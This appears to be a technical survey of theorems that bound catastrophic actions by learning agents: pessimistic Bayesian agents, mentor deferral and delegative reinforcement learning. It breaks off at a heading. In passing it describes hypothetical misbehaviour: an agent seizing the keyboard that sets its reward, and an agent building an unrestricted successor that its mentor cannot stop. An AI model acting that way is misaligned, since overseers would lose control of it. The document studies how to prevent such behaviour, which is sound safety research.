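# Prior-Based and Regularity-Based Bounds on Catastrophe in Learning Agents

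## Irreversible mistakes and what a bound on catastrophe promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, programs that choose actions in sequence, observe the results, and try to maximize their total reward, a number they receive after each action. An agent starts without knowing how its surroundings work and learns which actions bring high reward by trying them. Much of the field's theory consists of proofs that an agent trying actions in a sensible order will eventually do about as well as one that knew its surroundings from the start.

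Such proofs work only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They call any irreparable error a catastrophe, and the word has that sense here. The error need not be large, so one botched operation counts, as does a wrecked spacecraft. An agent that must avoid catastrophe has to judge some actions before trying them, so any proof that it will judge them well must assume something about how untried actions relate to what the agent already knows. Most work on this problem has relied on two kinds of assumption. One concerns the probability that the agent gives to the true description of its world before it has seen any data, and the other concerns how abruptly danger can change from one situation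 to the next.

### Heaven or Hell

A small example shows why some assumption is necessary. An agent faces two buttons that it has never pressed and cannot tell apart. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever. Hutter (2000) described an agent whose first output determines all its later credit in this way in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

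Suppose two worlds differ only in which button is the good one. Before its first press, the agent has the same information in both worlds, so it presses the left button with the same probability p. Over T steps, it loses about (1 − p)T in expectation if the left button is the good one and about pT if the right one is. The larger of these losses is at least T/2 for any p. Extra computing power or data does not help, because the first informative observation arrives together with the outcome. Waiting does not help either, because it is itself an action, and in this example the agent does not know that waiting is harmless.

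Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a variant in which action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action b moves it to a second state where the reward is 0 whatever it does. An agent that happens to begin with a can repeat it forever. But another world has a and b exchanged, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in before it acts. Its first choice is therefore a guess, and every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two worlds.

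The state that b leads to is a trap. Kosoy defines traps precisely using discounting, which weights a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ for some γ just below 1. Let V(s, γ) be the highest discounted total that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) can collect from state s, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it stays between 0 and 1. A setback that forfeits a hundred rewards lowers V by at most 100(1 − γ). This bound shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1, so only permanent losses can lower the limit of V. An action enters a trap when it lowers this limit. In the two-action example, the limit falls from 1 to 0.

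### Removing the problem by assumption

Theorists usually measure a learner by its regret, the shortfall of its performance against a reference policy, often the best possible one. They call a class of problems learnable if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. If the class includes problems with traps, worst-case regret grows in proportion to T, so *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) needs a further assumption to get its regret bound. Nearly everyone makes such an assumption, and the usual ones all remove the danger of traps from the problem.

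The simplest way to avoid irreversible mistakes is to divide time into episodes and return the agent to the start after each one, so that no trap lasts longer than an episode. This suits video games but is a poor model of surgery. Another way is to assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps directly. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that in such an environment "there is no such thing as real danger". Leike and colleagues use a subtler condition called recoverability. Suppose the agent follows the worst conceivable policy for a while and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the value lost, compared with following the best policy all along, approaches zero as the switch comes later.

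A less visible device is to change what regret measures. If the theorist compares the agent with the best policy *from the state the agent is now in*, an agent in Hell has no regret, because no policy does better from there. Asymptotic optimality, a standard goal in the theory of general environments, similarly requires the agent's value to converge to the best value still available to it. Leike and colleagues prove that their own agent achieves a form of asymptotic optimality, then warn readers against overstating the result. A trapped agent satisfies the definition, which also requires agents to explore possible traps because one might lead to high reward.

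Cohen and colleagues turned that warning into a theorem about agents whose value converges, with probability 1, to the best available value in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, infinitely often. So for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so constrained that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The proof assumes that near-maximal reward forever is not available (the "No Heaven" assumption), since an agent that had found it could stop exploring. The theorem concerns infinite time, so it does not show that an exploring agent will be destroyed or incapacitated within any particular finite period. It does undermine the idea that one can prove an exploration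 method good in a world without traps and then carry it over to a world that has them.

One can instead keep the traps and give the agent a mentor, a trusted policy (often a human) that it can ask to choose or show an action. Kosoy calls this an "advisor". Each request is a query, and a query in which the mentor acts on the agent's behalf is a delegation. The mentor is also a sensible reference for regret. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, where both start in the same state and each then follows its own sequence of states. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, this definition correctly gives a regret of T − 1.

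A single query to the mentor solves Heaven or Hell but not the general problem, and a mentor who must answer on every step is doing the agent's job. The usual requirement is that the number of queries grow more slowly than T, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. The agent then gets no advice in most situations, and must again judge actions that nobody has tried or shown it in those situations.

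### Why a small average is not enough

Suppose an agent runs a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe on every step, and the mentor runs none. The agent's average regret, measured as lost chance of survival, is only a millionth per step. Its chance of surviving a million steps is (1 − 10⁻⁶) to the power of a million, or about e⁻¹, roughly 37%. Over ten million steps, its chance of survival falls to about one in 22,000, although its average regret is the same.

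Requiring the average risk per step to shrink is not enough to prevent catastrophe. If the risk at each step of a T-step job is 1/√T, it goes to zero as the job gets longer, which ordinary learning theory would count as success. But a job of 10,000 steps then carries a 1% risk at each step, and the chance of finishing it without a catastrophe is practically zero.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore put the multiplication into the objective. The payoff $\mu_t$ on step t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened before. By the chain rule of probability the agent's overall chance of survival is the product

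$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the situation and $y_t$ the action, and the steps need not be independent. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The authors require the expected value of this regret to go to zero as T grows, even in the worst case. They call that subconstant regret, as against the merely sublinear regret of the standard theory. In the 2025 paper Plaut and colleagues take logarithms, so that the product becomes a sum. On any given run a logarithmic regret of r then means that the agent's survival chance is e⁻ʳ times the mentor's: a regret of 0.01 leaves it with 99% of the mentor's chance.

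Subconstant regret means that total regret approaches zero as the length of the job, T, grows. With a perfectly safe mentor, each step within a job can only add to the total, but a longer job can still have less total regret because the designer knows T in advance and tunes the agent to ask for help more readily when T is larger. For the total risk to approach zero, the average risk per step must fall faster than 1/T.

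The agent in this model never sees its payoffs. In real life, people can see whether a catastrophe occurred but almost never how probable it was, so they don't get frequent small corrections to learn from. The agent learns about safety only from the mentor's answers.

Sublinear regret can still limit the risk of catastrophe in some settings. If regret is measured in ordinary rewards, and the agent and mentor each continue from the states their own actions lead to, then entering Hell early with probability q adds about qT to regret, so regret can grow more slowly than T only if q goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove a related result that, under their assumptions, an algorithm whose total survival regret is at most R has reward regret of at most (T + 1)R. What a "no-regret" claim implies about catastrophe therefore depends on what the payoffs measure and on whether the reference policy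 is evaluated from the states the agent reaches or from those it would have reached itself.

### Three different promises

Researchers use the phrase "bound on catastrophe" for at least three kinds of theorem, and the differences are easy to miss. An industrial furnace run by a learning controller can illustrate each kind.

A first-occurrence bound limits the probability that an agent ever causes a given event before anyone else has. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove one for an agent that plans for the worst among the world models it finds plausible. For any event that a program can detect within certain limits on computing time and memory, a sufficiently cautious setting makes it as likely as desired that, over the agent's whole lifetime, the event either never happens or is first caused by the mentor. With such a setting, the controller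 will probably never be the first to crack the furnace lining, even if its designers never thought of cracked linings. But if the human operator, acting as mentor, cracks the lining once, the bound on that event no longer applies. The theorem also covers "a second crack" as a separate event, but with its own constant, which may be much less favourable.

A regret bound against a mentor limits only how much more dangerous the controller is than the operator it learns from. If the operator has a 5% chance of wrecking the furnace over the whole job, a controller with no regret may have that chance too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that their guarantee becomes trivial when the mentor is certain to fail eventually, and suggest that it may be better to drop the application where no almost-always-safe mentor exists. Kosoy's bound for delegative reinforcement learning, in which an advisor sometimes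 acts for the agent, is also a regret bound, but it compares the agent with the optimal policy.

A constraint bound is absolute. The designer names a quantity and a limit, and the theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the quantity stays within the limit on every step of the run. For example, a furnace might have a 99% chance of never exceeding its rated temperature. This is much stronger than a 99% chance per step, which would leave about a 0.004% chance of getting through a thousand steps. Constraint bounds are the clearest of the three kinds, but they require the most from the designer, who must know what to constrain and usually has to supply a safe starting point. Plaut and colleagues note that in the two results of this kind closest to their own work, the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the outset, observes the safety costs and gets periodic resets.

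### What entitles an agent to an opinion

All three kinds of theorem need some justification for an agent's beliefs about actions it has not tried. In the prior-based approach, the agent starts with a list of world models, which are hypotheses about how observations and rewards depend on the history so far and the action taken. Each model makes predictions about both tried and untried actions, so evidence about the tried ones bears on the rest. The regularity-based approach relies on a measure of similarity and a limit on how much risk can change between similar situations, and it needs no list of models.

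A *prior* is the probability that the agent gives to each world model before seeing any data. In Heaven or Hell, it might be one half for "left is good" and one half for "right is good". A *posterior* is the probability of each model after the agent updates on the data by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each model's prior by the probability that the model gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the mentor picks the good button nine times in ten, and the agent sees it pick the left one, the posterior for "left is good" is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so an agent whose prior excludes the true model can't learn it from data. Leike and colleagues recall that even when the prior includes the true model, a Bayesian agent may explore too little to lose its initial bias, and a sufficiently bad prior can keep it on an arbitrarily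 bad policy as long as that policy yields some reward.

A *Lipschitz constant* is the most that a function can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the furnace's risk changes by at most 0.001 per degree, its Lipschitz constant is 0.001, and the risk at a setting five degrees from a tested one differs by at most 0.005. Plaut and colleagues make a similar assumption about a mentor's advice, that it remains nearly as good in comparable situations. They prove that this assumption alone does not, in general, let an agent avoid catastrophe with few queries to the mentor.

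A *kernel norm* measures roughness more indirectly. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, here from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and the norm grows as a function varies more sharply between inputs that the kernel scores as similar. A function that equals +1 at one input and −1 at another must have a norm of at least 1.4 if the inputs' similarity is 0, and at least 10 if it is 0.98.

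Cohen and Hutter's bound on the probability of failure is inversely proportional to the prior probability of the true world, and Plaut and colleagues' bound on regret is proportional to the Lipschitz-type constant L. The agent can act without knowing either number, but anyone who wants to know how much protection a theorem gives needs the number in its bound.

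## Pessimism over a prior of world models

Cohen and Hutter's agent gets its protection almost entirely from the hypotheses in its prior. Their assumptions about the world are weak. What happens next may depend on the whole history of the interaction, the rules may change over time, and there may be traps. The designers never have to say which outcomes are bad, but they do have to assume that the true world is among the agent's world models and supply a mentor who will act whenever the agent asks.

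### How the agent chooses

The agent's list of world models may be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning its members can be numbered. A natural choice is every world that a program can simulate within some limit on time and memory. The agent gives each model ν a positive prior probability w(ν) and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation and reward. The agent also keeps a list of mentor models, the policies that the mentor might be following, and updates their probabilities only on steps when the mentor acts.

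At each step the agent ranks the world models by posterior probability and shortlists them from the top until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers set. For example, if five models have posteriors of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and β = 0.9, the shortlist is the first three, whose posteriors add up to 0.95.

For each policy, the agent computes the expected discounted reward in each model on the shortlist and takes the lowest as the policy's pessimistic value. It then picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. If one policy earns 0.9 in the two leading models and 0.1 in the third, while another earns 0.5 in all three, the agent picks the second policy. With β = 0.8, the third model would drop off the shortlist and the agent would pick the first. Raising β lengthens the shortlist and makes the agent more cautious.

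An agent like this avoids whatever it is unsure about, so it would learn very little without a mentor. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one mentor model from its posteriors and computes how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's own best pessimistic value plus random positive noise, the agent defers and the mentor chooses the action. The more the mentor might outperform the agent, the more likely the agent is to defer.

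The agent also defers whenever its best pessimistic value is exactly zero, which happens when every available policy earns nothing in at least one model on the shortlist. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. It occurs only finitely often because the designers always give the agent at least some small positive reward, while the agent's models still treat a reward of zero as possible. In a forum post presenting the agent, Cohen notes that if the designers failed to keep rewards above this floor, the safety result would still hold and only the performance results would fail.

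### The altered world

An event, in the sense of the theorem, is a set of histories that each end in an action. The event E happens when the agent's history, up to and including its latest action, belongs to the set. Let μ be the true world. Cohen and Hutter prove that

$$\Pr[\text{the agent is the first to cause } E] \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event. "The first" means that E has never happened before and that the agent, rather than the mentor, chose the action that completed it.

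The proof uses a false hypothesis, a world $\mu_E$ that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and pays a reward of zero forever afterwards. The agent's list already contains $\mu_E$, because it contains every program within the resource limit, and a program for $\mu_E$ needs only to run μ and check at each step whether E has happened. The check must use little enough computation that t checks over t steps still fit within the limit. If the limit is polynomial time, E can be any event that a polynomial-time program can recognise. The proof would also work for any other list that contains the altered version of each world on it.

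As long as E has not happened, μ and $\mu_E$ give the same probability to everything the agent has seen. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both by the same factor at every step, and the ratio of their posteriors stays at its initial value, which is the constant in the theorem:

$$c_E = \frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}.$$

A million steps of uneventful experience leave this ratio exactly where it started. The agent cannot learn that E is harmless without E happening.

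Now suppose that the posterior of $\mu_E$ is greater than 1 − β. The shortlist holds more than β of the total probability, so the models left off it together hold less than 1 − β, and $\mu_E$ must be on the shortlist. Any policy whose next action would cause E gets no reward in $\mu_E$, so its pessimistic value is zero. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that one. If no policy does, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses. The agent does not cause E in either case.

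### How far the truth can fall

So the agent can be the first to cause E only if the posterior of $\mu_E$ has fallen to 1 − β or below. Since that posterior is always $c_E$ times the posterior of μ, the true world must also look very unlikely. This can happen by bad luck, just as ten heads in a row from a fair coin fit the hypothesis of a biased coin much better than the truth.

To bound the bad luck, let w be the truth's current posterior and consider its reciprocal, 1/w, which grows as the truth comes to look less likely. Let μ(x) be the true probability of the next observation x, and let ξ(x) be the probability that the agent gives to x when it averages over all its models. After observing x, the agent's posterior for the truth is wμ(x)/ξ(x), so the reciprocal becomes ξ(x)/(wμ(x)). The observation x really does occur with probability μ(x), so the expected value of the new reciprocal is

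$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,\frac{\xi(x)}{w\,\mu(x)} \;=\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_x \xi(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{w}.$$

(It is lower still if the agent thinks it possible to see observations that cannot occur.) So the reciprocal never rises on average, whatever policy the agent follows.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. By Doob's inequality, a martingale that cannot go negative has at most a 1/c chance of *ever* reaching c times its starting value. Cohen and Hutter explain this bound by treating the martingale as the price of a share. If the chance were higher, one could buy the share at the start, sell it if its price rose by a factor of c, and profit on average from a fair game.

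The chance that the true world model's posterior ever falls to 1/c of its prior is therefore at most 1/c. If its prior is one in a thousand, its posterior has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to one in a hundred thousand. This bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, so there is no need to add up a separate risk for each step.

The agent can fail only if the posterior probability of the true world model $\mu$ falls from $w(\mu)$ to $(1-\beta)/c_E$, a drop by a factor of $c_E\,w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$. By Doob's inequality, the probability of such a drop is at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$, which is the theorem's bound.

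The argument proves slightly more than the theorem states. Whether the truth's posterior ever falls that far does not depend on the event, and a posterior that stays high enough to protect against one event also protects against every other event whose constant is at least as large. A single β therefore covers all these events simultaneously, with a single failure probability.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same martingale argument to bound the probability of a named harm. It multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the result. The argument needs no altered world, but every theory must assign the harm a probability, so somebody must have defined the harm.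 Cohen and Hutter avoid that requirement, but their bound includes the factor $c_E$ as a result.

### What β has to be

The theorem's denominator, $c_E\,w(\mu)$, equals $w(\mu_E)$, the prior mass of the altered world, so the bound depends on giving prior mass to that world as well as to the true one. If the designers knew the true world exactly and gave it a prior of 1, $\mu_E$ would have no prior mass, $c_E$ would be zero, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The agent would then maximize its reward in a world it understood perfectly, and would crack the furnace lining if that increased its reward. The pessimistic agent is restrained because it gives some credence to $\mu_E$, a false model that it has no means of refuting.

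An example shows how strong the false belief has to be. Suppose that the prior halves with each bit needed to describe a world, that the true world takes 20 bits, and that the event takes another 10. Then w(μ) is 2⁻²⁰ and $c_E$ is 2⁻¹⁰, so the altered world has a prior of 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. To keep the probability of failure at 1% or less, 1 − β can be at most a hundredth of that, so the shortlist may leave out at most about 9 × 10⁻¹² of the agent's total belief.

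Each additional bit halves the largest allowed value of 1 − β, and 20 bits is far too few to describe a world. If the shortest description took one kilobyte, which is still short, 1 − β would need about 2,470 zeros after the decimal point.

Cohen and Hutter think the factor w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor could act alone for the first N steps and the resulting posterior could serve as the agent's prior. In the example, this might at best bring w(μ) close to 1, so that 1 − β could be about 10⁻⁵, a far more comfortable number. But the mentor's steps do not change $c_E$, because they cannot separate μ from $\mu_E$ unless E happens. The posterior also gives weight to the altered worlds for every other event that has not yet happened, so w(μ) may stay well below 1.

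Designers could not calculate $c_E$ for a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. They can choose a β that protects the agent against all sufficiently simple events, and hope that these include the catastrophes worth worrying about. The theorem shows that a high enough β exists for each event, but it does not give a single β that works for all of them.

It is also unclear whether the agent would be useful at such a setting. Cohen and Hutter argue informally for its usefulness. They suggest, hesitantly, that people very often fail to notice patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. But in the worked example, 99% pessimism is far too low for safety. An agent pessimistic enough to be safe there could rely on a pattern only if the chance of its being a coincidence were below about one in a hundred billion.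 Cohen says he does not know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust.

According to *Safety cases for Pessimism*, a pessimistic agent cannot act if every action could plausibly end badly, and more training data helps because it shows that some courses of action have turned out fine. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, reviewing the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that any method that ignores what people value could both rule out all catastrophes and be useful enough to replace other techniques.

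Cohen in effect replies that much less pessimism might prevent the worst behaviour. He imagines an agent with two hypotheses about its reward. The first is that the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and the second is that it depends on which keys somebody presses on a particular keyboard. An agent that believed the second would have reason to seize the keyboard, and perhaps much else to keep control of it. If both hypotheses are on the shortlist, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case reward, because it would not satisfy the operators. The first hypothesis only has to be reasonably probable to be on the shortlist, so a moderate β might be enough. The argument is plausible but is not a theorem, and Cohen and Hutter themselves tell readers to demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

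### Who caused it, and when

The theorem concerns the action that completes E, and it protects very little if E is chosen carelessly. Suppose E is "the lining has cracked", and the agent overheats the furnace at step 10 and sees a crack in the next observation. At step 11, any action produces a history in which the lining has cracked, so all policies have a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then defers to the mentor, who counts as having caused E under the theorem.

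The useful event is "an action after which the lining will probably crack". Cohen points out that the theorem can also apply to the event of making something happen eventually with at least a given probability. One of his candidates for E is "everyone is probably about to be dead". Such events are harder to compute than the outcomes they refer to, because recognising them means working out consequences. They may lie outside the complexity class the designers allowed for, and if they don't, $c_E$ is likely to be smaller.

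The protection against E ends once the mentor has caused it, because the altered world allows only zero rewards after E and the next positive reward rules that world out.

The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events, so it covers a cure that nobody has tried before as well as a catastrophe. While the protection holds, no policy gains pessimistic value by causing an unprecedented E. Cohen and Hutter state this as a corollary about incentives, since it leaves the agent with no reason to pursue E as a means to reward.

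### Matching the mentor, eventually

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's pessimistic policy ends up at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Neither result bounds how long this takes.

All the models on the shortlist eventually predict correctly what will happen if the agent keeps its current policy, so its pessimistic value approaches its true value. Suppose the mentor could still do better by some fixed margin, again and again. Then the agent would keep deferring with a probability that did not shrink to zero, and the shortlist would also become accurate about the next step of the mentor's policy. The mentor's advantage would have to come from later steps, and the same reasoning applied to those steps pushes it ever further into the future. But discounting multiplies rewards k steps away by γᵏ, so the advantage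 would eventually be smaller than the supposed margin, which is a contradiction.

An agent whose prior covers all computable worlds may take a very long time to become confident that it will never see a negative reward. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, repeat a point from the earlier work that this confidence can grow more slowly than any computable function. Kosoy bounds total regret, but assumes a finite list of hypotheses.

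Like asymptotic optimality, the result about value compares policies from whatever history the agent has reached, so it does not rule out the agent falling into a trap. Nor do deferrals necessarily stop because their probability goes to zero. If the probability at step t were 1/t, the expected number of deferrals would still grow without limit. Shah summarizes the result as the agent querying the mentor only finitely many times, which is a stronger claim than Cohen and Hutter prove.

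### The coin-flipping mentor

As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action to which the mentor gives zero probability goes to zero, provided a program can recognise such actions within the resource limit. This follows from the safety theorem, because the mentor never takes such an action and the agent is unlikely to be the first to take one. An extremely pessimistic agent does not always become a copy of its mentor, however. Cohen and Hutter considered whether it would and found a counterexample.

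The agent can choose heads, which pays 1, or tails, which pays ½. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its value is always ¾. If the agent alternated between heads and tails with a discount factor of 0.9, its value would be about 0.763 just before each heads and about 0.737 just before each tails. By the performance result, the agent's value cannot keep falling below ¾ forever. Cohen and Hutter show that it would do so in any sequence without a lasting surplus of heads. So with probability 1 the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

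An observer wants to know whether the choices come from a fair coin or from one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the bias. If the agent makes the choices, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually. The observer can therefore tell the agent from the mentor, even though each of the agent's actions is one the mentor might have taken on that step.

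This example has an uncomfortable consequence for the safety theorem. Let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% sure. A short program can recognise E, so the theorem covers it, and for β close enough to 1 the agent is unlikely to make the choice that completes it. Yet E is certain to happen, so the mentor's coin must usually complete it, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to 99%. A mentor who would almost never have caused E alone causes it by taking over from the agent at a bad moment. E is harmless here, but the same pattern could be dangerous if the agent were controlling a furnace. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the general difficulty, writing that their own guarantees depend on the mentors never causing a bad event, even when they inherit a situation that other policies created.

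### A bound without the true world's prior

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is a simpler successor that keeps the idea of an imagined disaster but drops the shortlist of models. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L, for a large L. The agent maximizes ordinary expected value over all its models and hands control to a mentor when the best expected value it can find is −1 or less. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from what the mentors do. An agent used to good rewards has little more to gain and a lot to lose, which is why the title refers to handcuffs.

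Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on the event, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. The probability of the true world has disappeared from the condition. In effect, their proof alters every world in the prior at once, so that each has a version in which E brings −L forever. Together these versions keep at least a fixed share of the agent's belief until E happens, however badly the truth's own posterior does. Doob's inequality is no longer necessary, and the guarantee holds on every history, with no failure probability δ.

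The true world's prior returns as a cost in performance. The expected number of steps on which the agent hands over for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

With the earlier figures of 10 bits for the event and a prior of 2⁻²⁰ on the true model, a discount factor of 0.99, and C set optimistically to zero, the limit is about 1.4 million steps. Each additional bit in C doubles the limit. In return, Ebtekar and Cohen get a rate, which the 2020 agent lacks. On all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first T steps, their agent does at least nearly as well as its best mentor.

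They acknowledge that problems remain. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent also treats good surprises like bad ones, so it cannot reach a level of performance beyond its mentors' ability if doing so counts as a simple new event. Finally, the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

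### What an approximation can lose

Any real system would have to approximate these priors, perhaps with a neural network that learns to predict what follows each action. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that when the network's predictions are close to the ideal ones only *on average* over its training data, very little of the guarantee may remain for an individual world. The extra prediction error can be of order κη·2^K(μ), where η is the average error in training, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the world, and κ measures how much more often the agent reaches some situation than the training policy did. For a 20-bit world, 2^K(μ) is about a million. Errors of this order occur in infinitely many computable worlds, so better analysis will not remove them.

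Approximation is an even greater problem for the altered worlds. Suwandi notes that perfect training loss leaves predictions unconstrained at histories and actions that never occur in training. If the training data come from a mentor who never causes E, they contain no case in which E happens. A network could therefore match the ideal predictor everywhere in its training data while giving no weight to the possibility that E ends all reward, and only that possibility keeps the ideal agent away from E. Checking that the approximate agent defers at the same moments as the ideal one would not be enough, since Suwandi constructs a case in which the two agree about deferral and the guarantee of avoiding the event still fails to carry over.

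## Delegating to an advisor under a finite prior

The pessimistic agent is safe because it gives weight to disasters that have never happened, whereas delegative reinforcement learning relies on the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the advisor behaves and treats anything the advisor might do as safe. Kosoy makes much stronger assumptions than Cohen and Hutter, and in return proves a rate at which regret against the optimal policy shrinks and a limit on how often the agent needs help.

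### The sane advisor

The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent always observes its current state and knows the reward for each state, but it does not know these transition probabilities.

Each hypothesis consists of a world model and the probability that the advisor takes each action in each state. There are N hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/N, and one of them is true. When the agent delegates, the advisor's action affects the world exactly as the agent's own would, and the agent sees both the action and its result.

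Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if, in every state, it never takes an action that enters a trap and it takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε. "Long-term optimal" means optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. The theorem requires each hypothesis to pair a world with an advisor that is sane in that world. So if action a enters a trap in world k, hypothesis k must give the advisor zero probability of taking a. The agent can therefore learn about traps by learning about the advisor, without anyone falling into one.

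In one respect, this requires very little of the advisor. With ε = 0.1, the advisor may choose badly almost nine times in ten, provided the bad choices are recoverable. If every action is safe, an advisor who picks uniformly at random is sane for any ε below one divided by the number of actions. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor would lose a fixed share of the possible reward forever, so the agent has to outperform its advisor to achieve vanishing regret. Plaut and colleagues' agent, by contrast, is only meant to match its mentor.

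In another respect, the sanity assumption is strong, because "never" means probability zero. A surgeon who makes a fatal slip once in a million operations does not count as sane. If every hypothesis gave the advisor a tiny chance of taking every action, the agent would conclude that all actions were safe and would never ask for help. The advisor must also be sane in *every* state, including states that only the agent would have reached. For example, an operator who takes over a furnace in a configuration nobody has used before must still know which valves not to touch.

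### What the agent does

The agent uses a standard method called posterior sampling. It divides time into stretches of T steps. At the start of each stretch, it samples one hypothesis in proportion to the current probabilities, then tries to follow the best policy for that hypothesis until the stretch ends.

Before taking an action itself, the agent checks that the advisor has some chance of taking it in the present state under every hypothesis not yet discarded. If the check fails, the agent delegates. It then updates the probabilities of the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, discards any whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescales the rest. If it discards the sampled hypothesis partway through a stretch, it takes any action that passes the check until the stretch ends, and delegates when there is none.

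If the agent has not discarded the true hypothesis, any action it takes has passed the check against that hypothesis, so the real advisor might have taken it too. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so the action does not lead to one. The sampled hypothesis may be quite wrong, and the agent may waste a whole stretch acting on it, but it can recover.

In Heaven or Hell with two hypotheses, either the left button is good or the right one is, and the advisor presses only the good one. Whichever hypothesis the agent samples, the other rules out the button the agent would press. So the agent delegates once and learns which hypothesis is true from the button the advisor presses.

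A delegation is usually less informative. Suppose a furnace controller wants to raise the fuel flow and delegates to the operator. Under one hypothesis the operator raises the flow 10% of the time, and under another, equally probable hypothesis, the operator never does. If the operator raises the flow, the second hypothesis is ruled out. If the operator does something else, the probability of the first hypothesis drops only from 50% to about 47%, and the controller may have to delegate many more times.

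The threshold η stops this from going on indefinitely. Without it, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-billion probability could block a useful action for a very long time. Kosoy says that discarding hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks.

### Why the delegations run out

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. An agent with N equally likely hypotheses starts with an entropy of ln N, in units called nats, so ten hypotheses give about 2.3 nats. Each observation lowers the entropy, on average, by the information it carries about which hypothesis is true. Entropy cannot go below zero, so the agent can learn at most ln N nats in total.

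The agent may delegate because some hypothesis ruled out its preferred action. The sampled hypothesis has a probability of at least η, since the agent would otherwise have discarded it, and it gives the advisor a chance greater than ε of taking that action. The hypothesis that ruled out the action also has a probability of at least η, but it gives the advisor no chance of taking it. The agent therefore learns something whether or not the advisor takes the action. The agent also delegates when it has lost its sampled hypothesis and no action passes the check. Every action the advisor could take has then been ruled out by some surviving hypothesis, so the agent eliminates at least one hypothesis whatever the advisor does.

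Kosoy proves that, for ε below one divided by the number of actions, each delegation is worth at least

$$\eta \ln\!\left(1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}\right)$$

nats on average, which is about ηε/e when ε is small. Dividing the total by this minimum gives an expected number of delegations of order

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\varepsilon}.$$

This limit covers the agent's whole infinite life. With N = 10, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, each delegation yields at least 0.00038 nats, so the expected number of delegations is at most about 6,060.

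The entropy argument requires the agent's beliefs to be the true posterior, but they no longer are once the agent sets a small probability to zero. Kosoy therefore imagines a world with an extra signal that reveals the true hypothesis when the agent is about to discard it. If no signal appears, the agent can infer that none of the hypotheses it is about to discard is true, so discarding them is a legitimate Bayesian update in this world. The imaginary world differs from the real one only if the agent discards the true hypothesis.

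### The chance of discarding the truth

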